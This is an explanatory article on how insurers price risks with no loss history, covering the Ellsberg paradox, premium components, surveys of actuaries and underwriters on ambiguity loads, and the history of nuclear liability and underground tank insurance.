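# Ambiguity aversion in pricing and forecasting risks that have no loss history

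## What is an ambiguous risk, and what goes into an insurance price?

An insurer must set a price before anyone knows whether a loss will happen. This is routine for car accidents and house fires, because decades of claims show how often such losses occur and how much they cost. That record is called the *loss history*. Some risks have none, such as satellites in their early years and, today, AI systems that act on a company's behalf. An insurer can still make a best guess of the probability of a loss, but the guess is uncertain, and insurers usually charge more for such a risk than for one with the same probability and a long loss history. Sometimes they refuse to cover it at all. Economists call the preference for known probabilities over uncertain ones *ambiguity aversion*.

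### Risk and ambiguity

*Risk*, in the narrow sense, is uncertainty about an outcome whose probability is known, such as the toss of a fair coin. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probability itself. The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. The player chooses among four bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

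| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

The player first chooses between I and II, then between III and IV. Ellsberg found that people very often take I in the first pair and IV in the second. He tested this informally, by putting the bets to colleagues and seminar audiences that included several leading decision theorists. Laboratory experiments have since confirmed the pattern, according to the survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013).

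Each choice looks sensible alone, but no single probability for black is consistent with both. The chance of red is 1/3, so a player who prefers I to II must think the chance of black is below 1/3. Bet III wins unless the ball is black, and bet IV wins two times in three. A player who prefers IV to III must therefore think the chance of "not black" is below 2/3, which puts the chance of black above 1/3. Ordinary caution about money does not explain the choices either. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so anyone who prefers $100 to nothing and has a definite probability in mind should take the bet more likely to win.

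Both popular bets have a known chance of winning. An *ambiguity-neutral* player would treat the unknown mixture like its average, give black a 1/3 chance, and be indifferent between the bets in each pair. A minority of players prefer the ambiguous bets. Whether the majority are making a mistake is still disputed. The abstract of Ellsberg's paper describes the majority as people who do not actually expect the worst, but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates.

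Ellsberg attributed the behaviour to the quality of a person's information rather than the odds it supports. Ambiguity arises when evidence is scarce, and also when it is plentiful but conflicting. In a similar game with two urns, people who had seen a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn were less reluctant to bet on it, but would still pay much less to do so than to bet on the urn with known contents.

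Forty years earlier, the economist Frank Knight had drawn a related distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. As Machina and Siniscalchi explain, Knight thought that people could insure against risk but not uncertainty, because only the probability of a risk can be measured independently. In practice, insurers also cover uncertainty, at a price.

### Risks with no loss history

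Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, call a probability ambiguous for insurers when the statistics are too thin to estimate it, or when experts disagree because they start from different assumptions or theories. A long record removes most of the first problem. Suppose an insurer has covered 1,000 similar businesses for ten years and has paid 100 claims. It estimates a claim probability of 1 percent a year, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 percent from sampling error. Now suppose it has covered 50 users of a new product for one year and has paid no claims. A year without claims would happen 95 percent of the time if the true probability were 0.1 percent, about 60 percent of the time if it were 1 percent, and about 8 percent of the time if it were 5 percent. The insurer therefore can't easily tell whether the probability is 0.1 percent or ten times that.

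Actuaries, the specialists who estimate insured losses, usually start from past experience when setting a rate, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), a professional standard that is still a reference for regulated rates in the United States. When a customer's own record is too short to be credible, the actuary may use a standard remedy, the combined record of similar risks. This works for a new restaurant but works badly for a new technology, because the actuary has to guess which older risks are similar.

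Insurers may have more evidence about a rare event than about a new one. Major hurricanes seldom strike any one stretch of coast, so past claims alone are a poor guide to their frequency there. But meteorologists understand a good deal about how hurricanes form and move, and specialist firms simulate large numbers of storms to estimate how often a given loss will occur. Much doubt remains, as the philosopher Richard Bradley (2024) shows in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*. The standard database for the Atlantic coast of the United States contains about 300 storms, only a third of them major. Models that fit this small record equally well make different assumptions about which ocean temperatures matter and whether storm activity runs in long cycles, and a warming climate may move the relevant conditions outside the range of the record. A 2007 assessment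 for the state of Florida used 972 models.

Still, an insurer of hurricane risk has a set of worked-out models, and although it must choose among their estimates, it can see how far apart they are. With a new technology, there may be neither claims nor an accepted explanation of how losses occur. The range of reasonable probabilities then has no clear limits, and the insurer may have no credible estimate at all, because it cannot easily tell whether the experts it consults have thought of the main ways things can go wrong.

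Losses can be uncertain in size as well as frequency. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) classifies risks by both. In its scheme, life and car insurance have well-specified probabilities and known losses. Satellites and new products have ambiguous probabilities but known losses. Earthquakes and leaking underground tanks are uncertain in both respects and give insurers the most trouble.

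### Building a premium

In a simple case of the satellite kind, an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each covering a single loss of $100,000. The best estimate of the chance of that loss is 1 percent a year. The *expected loss*, which is the probability times the size of the loss, is $1,000 per policy and $1 million in total.

An insurer that charged only this would soon be in difficulty. Even if the estimate of 1 percent is exactly right and the losses are independent, claims exceed the average of ten in about four years out of ten. The insurer therefore needs a *capital reserve*, money held to pay claims in a very bad year. It decides how much to hold by applying a *survival constraint*, a limit on the yearly chance that claims will exhaust its funds. In the European Union, the law sets this limit. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, an article of EU law published by the insurance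 supervisor EIOPA, requires an insurer to hold enough to absorb its losses over one year with 99.5 percent confidence, which limits its chance of failure to 1 in 200 a year.

For the 1,000 policies, the chance of more than 18 claims in a year is about 0.7 percent, which is too high to meet the constraint. The chance of more than 19 is about 0.3 percent, which meets it. The insurer must therefore be able to pay 19 claims, or $1.9 million.

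Capital has a cost, because the investors who supply it could earn a return elsewhere. This gives the basic premium formula, which Bradley derives in two steps. The expected profit on a new contract is its price minus its expected loss. The contract is worth selling only if that profit at least covers the return that investors require on the additional capital. So the lowest acceptable price is:

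**premium = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital the contract requires**

The extra capital is the amount the survival constraint requires with the new contract minus the amount it required without it. If the insurer has no other business and capital costs 10 percent a year (a round figure for illustration), the second term is $190,000 for the whole group, or $190 per policy. This is the *risk load*, the part of the price that pays for variability under known probabilities. An insurer that counts its premium income towards the 19 claims would need only about $0.9 million of capital, and its risk load would be about $90 per policy. EU rules use a lower cost-of-capital rate, but only to calculate the margin that insurers add to their reserves. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) reports that a reform is cutting that rate from 6 to 4.75 percent.

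Dependence between losses can greatly raise the price of insurance. Suppose a single event would hit all 1,000 policyholders together, with a known probability of 1 percent. The expected loss stays at $1,000 per policy, but there is now a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $100 million loss. That breaches the 1-in-200 limit, so the insurer must hold the full $100 million. At 10 percent, this capital costs $10 million a year, and the price per policy rises from $1,190 to $11,000 without any ambiguity. If the event had a probability of 0.4 percent, the rule would require no capital, because it limits only how often the insurer fails, whatever the size of the loss.

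The *ambiguity load* is the amount an insurer adds because it does not trust the 1 percent estimate. The formula has no separate term for it, so an insurer can include it by using a more pessimistic probability in the expected loss or the capital requirement, or by multiplying the result by a factor. Many actuaries multiply. Kunreuther and colleagues reproduce the calculations of one who had to price a 35 percent chance of losing $100,000. When the probability was well specified, this actuary quoted the expected loss, $35,000. When it was ambiguous, the actuary multiplied by 1.25, noted "Conf factor" beside the sum, and quoted $43,750. The $8,750 difference is entirely an ambiguity load, since nothing else had changed.

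Another actuary in the same survey priced the same kind of policy as in the running example, covering a $100,000 loss with an ambiguous probability of 1 percent. The actuary multiplied the $1,000 expected loss by 100/70 to get $1,429, then rounded up to $1,450. The $450 increase could be partly or wholly an ordinary margin, because dividing by 0.70 is also a common way to allow for expenses and profit when an insurer expects 70 cents of each premium dollar to go on claims. Kunreuther and colleagues treat the whole increase as an adjustment for uncertainty, but checking this would require the same actuary's quote for a well-specified 1 percent risk. Hogarth and Kunreuther note that the actuarial literature recommends a multiplier for ambiguous risks but does not discuss how to choose it.

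The last part of the price is *expenses*, which in the Casualty Actuarial Society's list include the cost of settling claims, commissions to brokers, taxes and general administration. The price before expenses and profit is the *pure premium*. If expenses make up a quarter of the final price, and the insurer applies the first actuary's factor of 1.25 to the expected loss, a policy in the running example is priced as follows.

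| Part of the premium | Per policy | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,000 | 1 percent of $100,000 |
| Risk load | $190 | 10 percent of $1.9 million, shared among 1,000 policies |
| Ambiguity load | $250 | illustrative factor of 1.25 on the expected loss |
| Expenses | $480 | one quarter of the final price |
| Price to the customer | $1,920 | |

The Casualty Actuarial Society's principles allow for both loads under other names. Under them, a rate should include a charge for random variation around the expected costs, as part of the profit provision, and a charge for systematic variation of the estimated costs from the expected ones, as part of the contingency provision. The second charge is the closest the principles come to an ambiguity load. If the true probability is 2 percent, the estimate is wrong for all 1,000 policies at once, and selling more policies does not average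 out the error.

### Who sets the price

Three people, often in two different companies, help set the price of a large or unusual risk. The actuary uses past data to recommend a pure premium. The underwriter decides whether to offer cover and what to charge. The third is an underwriter at a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. A reinsurer typically takes a *layer* of the losses. In the running example, it might pay for every claim after the fifteenth in a year, up to some maximum. Regulators influence all three through capital rules and warning signs. In the United States in the early 1990s, for instance, a company whose premiums exceeded three times its surplus could expect closer examination.

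Kunreuther and colleagues point out that an actuary may raise the pure premium because the probability is uncertain, and an underwriter who does not realise this may raise it again for the same reason. If each multiplies it by 1.25, a premium of $1,000 becomes about $1,560. The actuary also has a reason to err on the high side. Hogarth and Kunreuther observe that part of the job is to justify recommendations to underwriters, and a cautious figure is easier to defend.

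The reinsurer's role matters most for risks with no loss history. Reinsurers cover the rare, very large losses, which have the least data, so the ambiguity in a risk tends to be greatest in their layers. When they raise their prices or narrow the layers they will accept, the first insurer has to charge more or offer less. If no reinsurer will take the risk, the first insurer is likely to withdraw the policy, whatever probability its own actuary estimates.

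## How much more do insurance professionals charge when the probability is uncertain?

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Researchers describe an imaginary loss to actuaries or underwriters, tell some of them that its probability is well established and others that experts disagree about it, and ask for a price. In most surveys, respondents charge roughly 20 to 70 percent more when the probability is uncertain. In the most extreme cases, the typical price is about ten times higher. In a 2011 survey, simple averaging may account for most of the increase.

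### Aversion fades as losses become likelier

Hogarth and Kunreuther began with experiments, published in 1989, in which people trained in economics, including professional actuaries, priced insurance as either a firm selling it or a consumer buying it. When a loss was unlikely, people in both roles gave higher prices if its probability was ambiguous than if it was known. The difference shrank as the loss became more likely. At high probabilities, consumers preferred ambiguity, so they would pay less for insurance when the chance of a loss was ambiguous.

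Einhorn and Hogarth, in *Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Probabilistic Inference*, had already proposed a rule that fits this pattern. They suggested that people start from a best estimate, *p*, which serves as an anchor, and then imagine other values the probability might have. Imagined higher values pull the judgement up, and imagined lower values pull it down. The result is:

**adjusted probability = p + θ × (1 − p − p^β)**

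Here θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how ambiguous the situation seems. At zero, people use their best estimate. β (beta) captures their attitude. If β is 1, they give equal weight to higher and lower values, and if it is above 1, they give less weight to the lower ones, as an insurer worried about losses might.

With θ at 0.1 and β at 1, a best estimate of 1 percent becomes 10.8 percent, and an estimate of 10 percent becomes 18 percent. An estimate of 50 percent does not change, and one of 90 percent falls to 82 percent. A low estimate rises because there is far more room above it than below it. The rule matters so much for rare losses because a small absolute change can multiply a low probability many times over.

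### Actuaries pricing a warranty

Hogarth and Kunreuther then mailed a survey to the 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America. They received usable answers from 463 members, or 40 percent, a good rate for a postal survey. Respondents had worked as actuaries for almost 14 years on average.

Each actuary advised an imaginary computer manufacturer on the lowest pure premium it should charge for a one-year warranty on a single component that would cost $100 to repair. The 24 versions of the question varied the number of computers the company would sell (10,000 or 100,000), the chance of failure (0.1, 1 or 10 percent), whether failures were independent or would strike every computer at once, and whether the probability was known or ambiguous. In the known versions, experts had checked company records, run their own tests and agreed on the probability. In the ambiguous versions,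 test results had confused the experts, and the actuary had a best estimate but no confidence in it.

Kunreuther and colleagues later reported the results for 100,000 computers as the amount of cover that a dollar of premium buys. At a 1 percent chance of failure, a price equal to the expected loss would buy $100 of cover per dollar. When all the computers would fail together, the median actuary offered $82 of cover per dollar if the probability was known and $9 if it was ambiguous. Ambiguity therefore raised the price of a $100 warranty from about $1.22 to about $11.11. The higher price would equal the expected loss only if the probability of failure were 11.1 percent. The table converts all the medians into multiples of the expected loss.

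| Failures | Probability | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | known | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| Independent | ambiguous | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| All at once | known | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| All at once | ambiguous | 10 | 11 | 2.5 |

The bottom two rows are the cleaner test, because an ambiguity-neutral actuary would have charged the same price in both. But only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so a few unusual answers could change any one figure substantially.

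The drop from 82 to 9 is one of the most extreme results in the survey, so it is best quoted alongside the averages over the whole experiment, which are steadier and show a much smaller effect. Hogarth and Kunreuther divided the expected loss by the quoted price, so a lower ratio means a higher price relative to the expected loss. When the computers would fail independently, the average ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.56 once the probability became ambiguous, meaning a price about 50 percent higher. When all the computers would fail together, it fell from 0.60 to 0.36, meaning a price about two-thirds higher. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

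The prices fit Einhorn and Hogarth's rule only in part. As the rule implies, ambiguity raised prices by a much larger factor at 0.1 and 1 percent than at 10 percent. But if θ and β stay the same, the rule also implies that the number of percentage points added to the probability should be largest for the rarest loss, and the actuaries' prices imply the smallest addition there. For failures that would strike every computer, their median prices imply an addition of about 1 percentage point at a best estimate of 0.1 percent, 10 points at 1 percent and 15 points at 10 percent. To reproduce this with β at 1, θ would have to be about twenty times larger for the most likely failure than for the rarest. Actuaries may find a 0.1 percent estimate less doubtful than a 10 percent one, but it seems more plausible that many of them multiply the expected loss instead of adjusting the probability.

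The survey gives weaker evidence than the earlier experiments that the effect of ambiguity shrinks as losses become more likely. The averages point that way, but Hogarth and Kunreuther list only ambiguity, correlation and the level of probability among their statistically significant effects, with no interaction between them. Prices were higher relative to expected loss at lower probabilities whether or not there was ambiguity.

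### What the actuaries wrote beside their answers

Actuaries wrote comments on 89 of the questionnaires, and 70 of these explained how the actuary had reached a price. Nearly all started from the expected loss. Twenty quoted exactly that amount, and 30 calculated or mentioned it and then gave a higher price without saying why. Fifteen applied an explicit adjustment for the risk, like the "Conf factor" of 1.25 described earlier. Only five used a formula that added a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely losses vary around their average.

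The adjustments varied a good deal. One actuary, pricing an ambiguous 0.1 percent chance of losing $100, wanted a "20% hedge" and quoted 12 cents against an expected loss of 10 cents. The actuary who multiplied the expected loss by 100/70 at 1 percent used 100/80 for an ambiguous 65 percent chance of the same $100,000 loss, and quoted $81,250. That actuary's multiplier fell from 1.43 to 1.25 as the loss became more likely, which fits the fading pattern, though it is only one person's pricing.

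None of the respondents wrote down a calculation of how much the risk would increase the chance of insolvency. The design of the scenarios may be the reason, since several respondents complained that they weren't told how much the company could afford to lose.

Six more actuaries said they would refuse to insure the risk. All six had an ambiguous scenario, and in five of these the failures would strike every computer together. The price averages understate the reaction to ambiguity because they leave these actuaries out. Hogarth and Kunreuther also discussed some scenarios with five other actuaries. One of them, given a correlated, ambiguous risk with a best estimate of 10 percent, was inclined to refuse it or charge a premium close to the full amount of the loss. This actuary cited the lack of diversification, the doubtful estimate and the danger of ruin, and worried about how directors,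 stockholders, regulators and the trade press would react to a large loss.

### Underwriters and reinsurers

Underwriters decide the prices that actuaries recommend, so Kunreuther and colleagues sent questionnaires to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies. They received 171 replies from 43 of the companies, a response rate of 19 percent. The underwriters priced an unnamed "neutral" risk and one specific risk, which was either earthquake damage to a factory or liability for leaks from an underground tank of toxic chemicals.

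In the version with the fullest published results, the best estimate was a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. The researchers made the probability ambiguous, the size of the loss uncertain, or both. An uncertain loss could be anywhere in a range centred on the best estimate, for example from nothing to $2 million. The premiums below come from the average cover per dollar and are rounded to the nearest $100.

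| Risk | Both known | Ambiguous probability | Uncertain loss | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Storage tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

For the storage tank, an ambiguous probability alone raised the premium by about 54 percent, and uncertainty about both the probability and the loss raised it by about 84 percent. Ambiguity alone also added about 54 percent for the neutral risk, but only 19 percent for the earthquake, perhaps because underwriters already had doubts about earthquakes and did not fully believe that all the experts agreed. Consistent with this, they charged more for an earthquake than for the neutral risk when both the probability and the loss were supposedly known.

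Even in the table's first column, where only the outcome was uncertain, underwriters charged 1.6 to 2 times the expected loss, although the researchers had told them to leave out expenses, commissions, taxes and profit. Kunreuther and colleagues suspect that many were thinking about the effect on their company's whole portfolio, despite the instructions. If so, the quotes include a risk load as well as any ambiguity load, and the effect of ambiguity is better measured by comparing columns. The groups were also small, with 23 to 32 underwriters answering about each risk.

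The survey of reinsurers is weaker evidence still. Kunreuther and colleagues tried to reach the whole industry in the United States, sending 1,390 questionnaires to underwriters of reinsurance and of unusual risks that ordinary insurers avoid. They got 123 usable replies, or 9 percent. Because they had promised anonymity, they could not follow up to check whether those who replied were typical. Respondents priced a layer of excess cover for which the best estimate of the chance of a loss was 0.5 percent. The table gives the premiums as multiples of the expected loss.

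| Risk | Both known | Ambiguous probability | Uncertain loss | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| Earthquake | 1.38 | 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.96 |
| Defective batch of products | 1.69 | 2.86 | 2.47 | 3.39 |

An ambiguous probability raised the price of the neutral risk by about 50 percent, the earthquake by 26 percent and the defective products by 69 percent. The price of 0.84 times the expected loss is odd because, taken literally, it means reinsurers were willing to lose money on a neutral risk with a known probability. The measure may be responsible, since averaging the cover that each dollar buys gives great weight to very low quotes. If nine reinsurers charged a quarter more than the expected loss and a tenth charged only a fifth of it, perhaps by misplacing a decimal point, the average would look like a price of about 0.82 times the expected loss.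 The survey of actuaries avoided this problem by dropping the four answers that fell below the expected loss. Whatever the cause, the price levels in this table deserve little trust, though prices were higher for all three risks when the probability was ambiguous.

The researchers also interviewed reinsurance underwriters. If experts disagreed about a probability, or the risk was unfamiliar, the underwriters would usually offer cover at a higher price. They tended to refuse cover at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact, or could not tell how good their information was. Refusing makes sense if they fear *adverse selection*, in which the customers most eager to buy are those who know that their own risk is worse than it looks. Their decisions also depended heavily on whether they trusted the first insurer's underwriter.

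### Experts who disagree and experts who are vague

The earlier surveys described ambiguity loosely, as wide disagreement plus a lot of uncertainty. Later researchers distinguished *imprecise ambiguity*, where experts agree on a range of probabilities but not on a point within it, from *conflict ambiguity*, where each expert gives a precise figure and the figures differ. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. The actuaries charged significantly more for ambiguous risks than for risks with known probabilities, and more under conflict ambiguity than under imprecise ambiguity.

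Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, repeated the comparison in the United States. Two trade associations announced an online questionnaire to their members, so the response rate is unknown. Eighty people completed it in early 2008, about two-thirds of them actuaries and only three of them underwriters. More than three-quarters had held their job for five years or less, so the group was much less experienced than the actuaries in the warranty survey.

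The respondents imagined an insurer with 1,000 homeowners as customers. A flood, hurricane or fire that severely damaged a home would cost the insurer $100,000. Two modelling firms had estimated the yearly probability. In the known version, both said 1 percent. In the imprecise version, both gave a range from 0.5 to 2 percent. In the conflict version, both were confident, but one said 0.5 percent and the other said 2 percent. Respondents each saw three scenarios, with a different hazard and a different version of the estimates in each, and quoted a pure premium for one year and for each year of a 20-year contract. The one-year results below are geometric means, averages that limit the effect of a few very high quotes.

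| Hazard | 1 percent, known | Range of 0.5 to 2 percent | 0.5 percent against 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Over all three hazards, respondents charged on average 25 percent more when the probability was imprecise and 30 percent more when estimates of it conflicted. The median price rose further, from $1,000 for a known probability to $1,500 for an imprecise one and $1,925 for conflicting estimates. Of the 80 respondents, 41 charged more in both ambiguous scenarios than in the known one, 16 in only one, and 23 in neither.

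The French result about conflict did not clearly reappear. Across all hazards, premiums were 4.5 percent higher when the firms disagreed (conflict) than when both gave the same range (imprecision), a difference that could easily be chance. Premiums under conflict were 8.5 percent higher for floods and 13.9 percent higher for hurricanes, but neither difference was statistically significant. For fires, they were 8.3 percent lower, and 29.4 percent lower on the 20-year contract.

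Only those two fire results were statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time (4.9 percent and 1.3 percent). But Cabantous and colleagues made six comparisons, covering three hazards and two contract lengths, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will appear significant by luck. A standard correction would lower the threshold to about 0.8 percent, which neither result meets. The median one-year premium for fire was also the same, $1,500, under conflict and imprecision. It is safer to conclude that the survey found no reliable difference between the two in either direction.

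The researchers had expected insurers to see disagreement between the two firms as a sign that one was incompetent, and to charge more for that reason. Insurers did doubt the firms' competence more when they disagreed, but only for fire. All the respondents considered both firms competent when the firms agreed on a precise probability of fire, compared with 79 percent when the firms gave the same range and 60 percent when they disagreed. Yet fire was the hazard for which insurers charged less when the firms disagreed than when they gave the same range.

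Respondents' sense of what is unusual also depended on the hazard. For fires, 70 percent saw nothing unusual in two firms agreeing on a probability of exactly 1 percent. For hurricanes, 52 percent found such agreement unusual, while only 32 percent found a shared range unusual. Respondents who knew that hurricane models differ may have found precise agreement a little suspicious.

### The averaging problem

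The increase of 25 to 30 percent in the American survey may have a simpler explanation than ambiguity aversion. Suppose an insurer that is indifferent to ambiguity thinks the two modelling firms are equally likely to be right. It would expect 5 claims from its 1,000 homeowners if the first firm is right and 20 if the second is, which averages to 12.5 claims, or a probability of 1.25 percent. The expected loss is then $1,250 per home, 25 percent more than the $1,000 in the known version, so the insurer would raise its price by about a quarter.

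The mismatch arose because Cabantous and colleagues chose 1 percent as the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 percent (the square root of their product), but an expected loss depends on the arithmetic mean, which is 1.25 percent. An insurer that takes the midpoint of the range also arrives at 1.25 percent.

A rough benchmark adds 25 percent to each price for the known probability, assuming that an insurer's ordinary margin rises in proportion to the expected loss. For all the hazards together, the benchmark is $1,601, and the actual prices were $1,596 for the range and $1,668 for the conflict, so almost nothing remains to be explained by aversion. The conflict prices were 3 to 5 percent above the benchmark for each hazard. The range prices were below it for floods and hurricanes, and about 14 percent above it for fires.

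The median price for the known probability was exactly the expected loss, $1,000, while the medians for the range and the conflict were 20 and 54 percent above $1,250. Averaging therefore may not explain everything. Many respondents may have averaged, and others may have leaned towards the higher estimate.

Cabantous and colleagues checked for this problem by subtracting the averaged expected loss from each quote and comparing what was left. In the accepted manuscript, they mistakenly subtracted $1,125. The published article uses the correct figure, $1,250, which is 1.25 percent of $100,000. With $1,125, the remainder was significantly larger under both kinds of ambiguity, for one-year and 20-year contracts alike. With $1,250, the difference is still significant for one-year contracts, though less strongly, and is no longer significant for 20-year contracts.

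After the correction, the average amount left over in the one-year quotes is about $632 when the probability is known, $857 when it is given as a range, and $823 when estimates of it conflict. The extra load for uncertainty is about $190 to $225 per policy, or 15 to 18 percent of the expected loss. These averages are sensitive to a few very high quotes, and the calculation assumes that the ordinary margin is a fixed number of dollars. The true figure could be close to zero, but 15 to 18 percent is still a fairer estimate from this survey than 25 to 30 percent.

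The earlier surveys do not have exactly this flaw, because they gave a best estimate without a range. But they did not fix the average probability respondents had in mind, and for a rare event the average can be higher than the best estimate. Some of the price increase in those surveys may therefore also reflect a higher expected loss rather than aversion to ambiguity. A median price of eleven times the expected loss is much harder to explain this way, because the average probability would have to be around 9 percent even after allowing for the margin actuaries charged when the probability was known.

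### What hypothetical answers can show

All of these surveys asked professionals what they would charge, and no one lost money by answering badly. The questions took about 15 minutes, and respondents usually had no information about their employer's funds. They also had no competitors and no customers who might go elsewhere, so they could quote a cautious price without losing business. A professional who would add 50 percent to a price in a survey might add only 10 percent if a rival were offering cover for less, and might refuse to offer cover at all if someone could lose their job over the policy.

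There are few real prices to check the survey answers against, because, as Hogarth and Kunreuther point out, it is hard to find policies that differ only in whether the probability is ambiguous. They do describe a television manufacturer that promised, before the 1986 football World Cup, to pay for sets customers had bought in the preceding months if Belgium won. Bookmakers gave odds of 25 to 1 against, and the manufacturer paid about $30,000 to insure a $300,000 loss, more than two and a half times the expected loss implied by the odds. But this is a single case, and unlike the survey answers, the price had to cover the insurer's expenses and profit.

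Paying people for their answers does not necessarily remove the effect. Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance*, surveyed more than 4,000 American adults. Each imagined owning a machine that would pay them $5 unless it broke down, and stated the most they would pay for full cover. The computer then drew a price at random. Anyone whose limit was at or above that price bought the cover at that price, so overstating the limit could lead to a bad purchase. When the probability of loss was low, uncertainty about it raised the amount people would pay by as much as 100 percent of the expected loss. The increase shrank as the loss became more likely, as in the earliest experiments.

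This design also addresses the averaging problem. The uncertain ranges were centred on the known probabilities, so people compared, for example, 10 percent with a range of 1 to 19 percent. Half the respondents also learned that every value in the range was equally likely, which makes the average exactly 10 percent, and they answered much as the others did. But the respondents were members of the public spending a few dollars to protect themselves, whereas insurers sell protection. The experiment makes it more plausible that the professionals' answers reflect a real dislike of ambiguity, but it does not measure how large an insurer's load would be.

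The surveys of professionals are most useful for comparisons. The researchers assigned the warranty scenarios at random and changed one feature at a time, so the description of the probability must have caused the higher prices in the ambiguous versions, at least among the actuaries who replied. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over to a real market. Hogarth and Kunreuther expected ambiguity to have the least effect where professionals trade often and quickly learn the results of their decisions. An insurer that covers a rare or new kind of loss may wait years for its first claim, and until then it has little way to find out whether its load was too high.

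## What have insurers done with earlier risks that had no loss history?

Insurers have overpriced some new risks, underpriced others, and done both in turn with several. Most often they have covered a risk for little or nothing until a disaster, then charged a great deal or stopped covering it. Nuclear power and underground fuel tanks are exceptions, because insurers were wary of both from the start.

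Insurers' prices also had to cover capital costs, expenses and profit, so they are less direct evidence of an ambiguity load than the survey answers are.

### Nuclear liability after 1957

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, which soon asked insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an industry account from about 1959, Butler guessed that the world's liability insurers together would then have covered any one risk for at most $20 million.

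When the Atomic Energy Commission studied the yearly chance of a serious accident at a large reactor, some experts thought it too uncertain to put a number on, while others gave figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Estimates of property damage ranged from about $500,000 to $7 billion, and estimates of deaths from none to 3,400.

When insurers began covering nuclear reactors, they mainly limited how much they could lose. In 1956 they formed two pools, with 141 and 105 member companies, which together offered up to $60 million of coverage for each reactor. Members gave up the right to insure reactors on their own. Earlier American pools had lost money because they let companies choose which risks to hand over, and companies handed over the ones they did not want. Members also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary liability policies, so that no reinsurer would have to pay twice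 for the same accident.

For larger losses, the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 required operators of big power reactors to buy all the private cover available, promised up to $500 million of federal money above that, and capped legal liability at the total, then $560 million. If the worst estimate of damage had come true, more than nine-tenths of property losses would have been above the cap, and victims would have had no legal claim to recover them.

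If a reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 100,000, a full payment of $60 million has an expected cost of $600 a year per reactor. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the expected cost is 6 cents. The larger pool expected to collect a little over $500,000 in 1959, before the large power reactors under construction had opened. That was enough to pay one full policy about once a century, while even at the most pessimistic odds, a hundred large reactors would have a serious accident only once in a thousand years. The pools therefore seem to have charged many times the expected loss from a major accident. But the premiums also paid for smaller accidents and for overheads, which Butler called heavy, so we can't tell from the total how much of the difference was an ambiguity load.

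The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American power reactor, did not use up the pools' available cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that nuclear insurance has been profitable in the United States and elsewhere, and that insurers seem to successfully price the part of the risk they carry. But profit is weak evidence of accurate pricing, because a pool that charged too little for a meltdown would still make money in every year without one.

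The pool has refunded part of operators' premiums under an industry credit rating plan. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists the refunds through 2018. For large reactors, a promise by the operators has also replaced the federal money. If an accident exhausts the private cover, they owe up to $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. The NRC puts this second layer at about $15 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about anything beyond it.

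Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003) explain in *Ambiguity and the Insurance of Catastrophic Losses* why charging after the event suits an ambiguous risk. An insurer that does not know the expected loss cannot tell what to charge in advance. If members pay once the losses are known, that problem almost disappears, and they only have to agree on how to share the bill. However, some members may be unable to pay their share.

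Price-Anderson has become a precedent in writing on AI liability, for example in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The second layer works partly because the government licenses every reactor and so knows whom to charge.

### Underground storage tanks in the 1980s

The unknown probability that an underground tank would leak turned out to be high. Kunreuther and colleagues report that the United States had about 1.5 million regulated tanks holding petroleum or hazardous chemicals, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated at least a quarter of them were leaking. Cleaning up a small leak cost about $7,500, and a large one could cost more than $1 million. A test cost about $1,000, and many small businesses avoided it.

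Even if every leak had been small, cleaning up the existing leaks would have cost an average of nearly $1,900 per tank. An insurer that sold cover without a leak test could expect claims, and adverse selection would probably add to them. Few insurers sold cover at all, and an insurance consultant told Congress in 1983–84 that companies saw the tanks as "an unknown risk".

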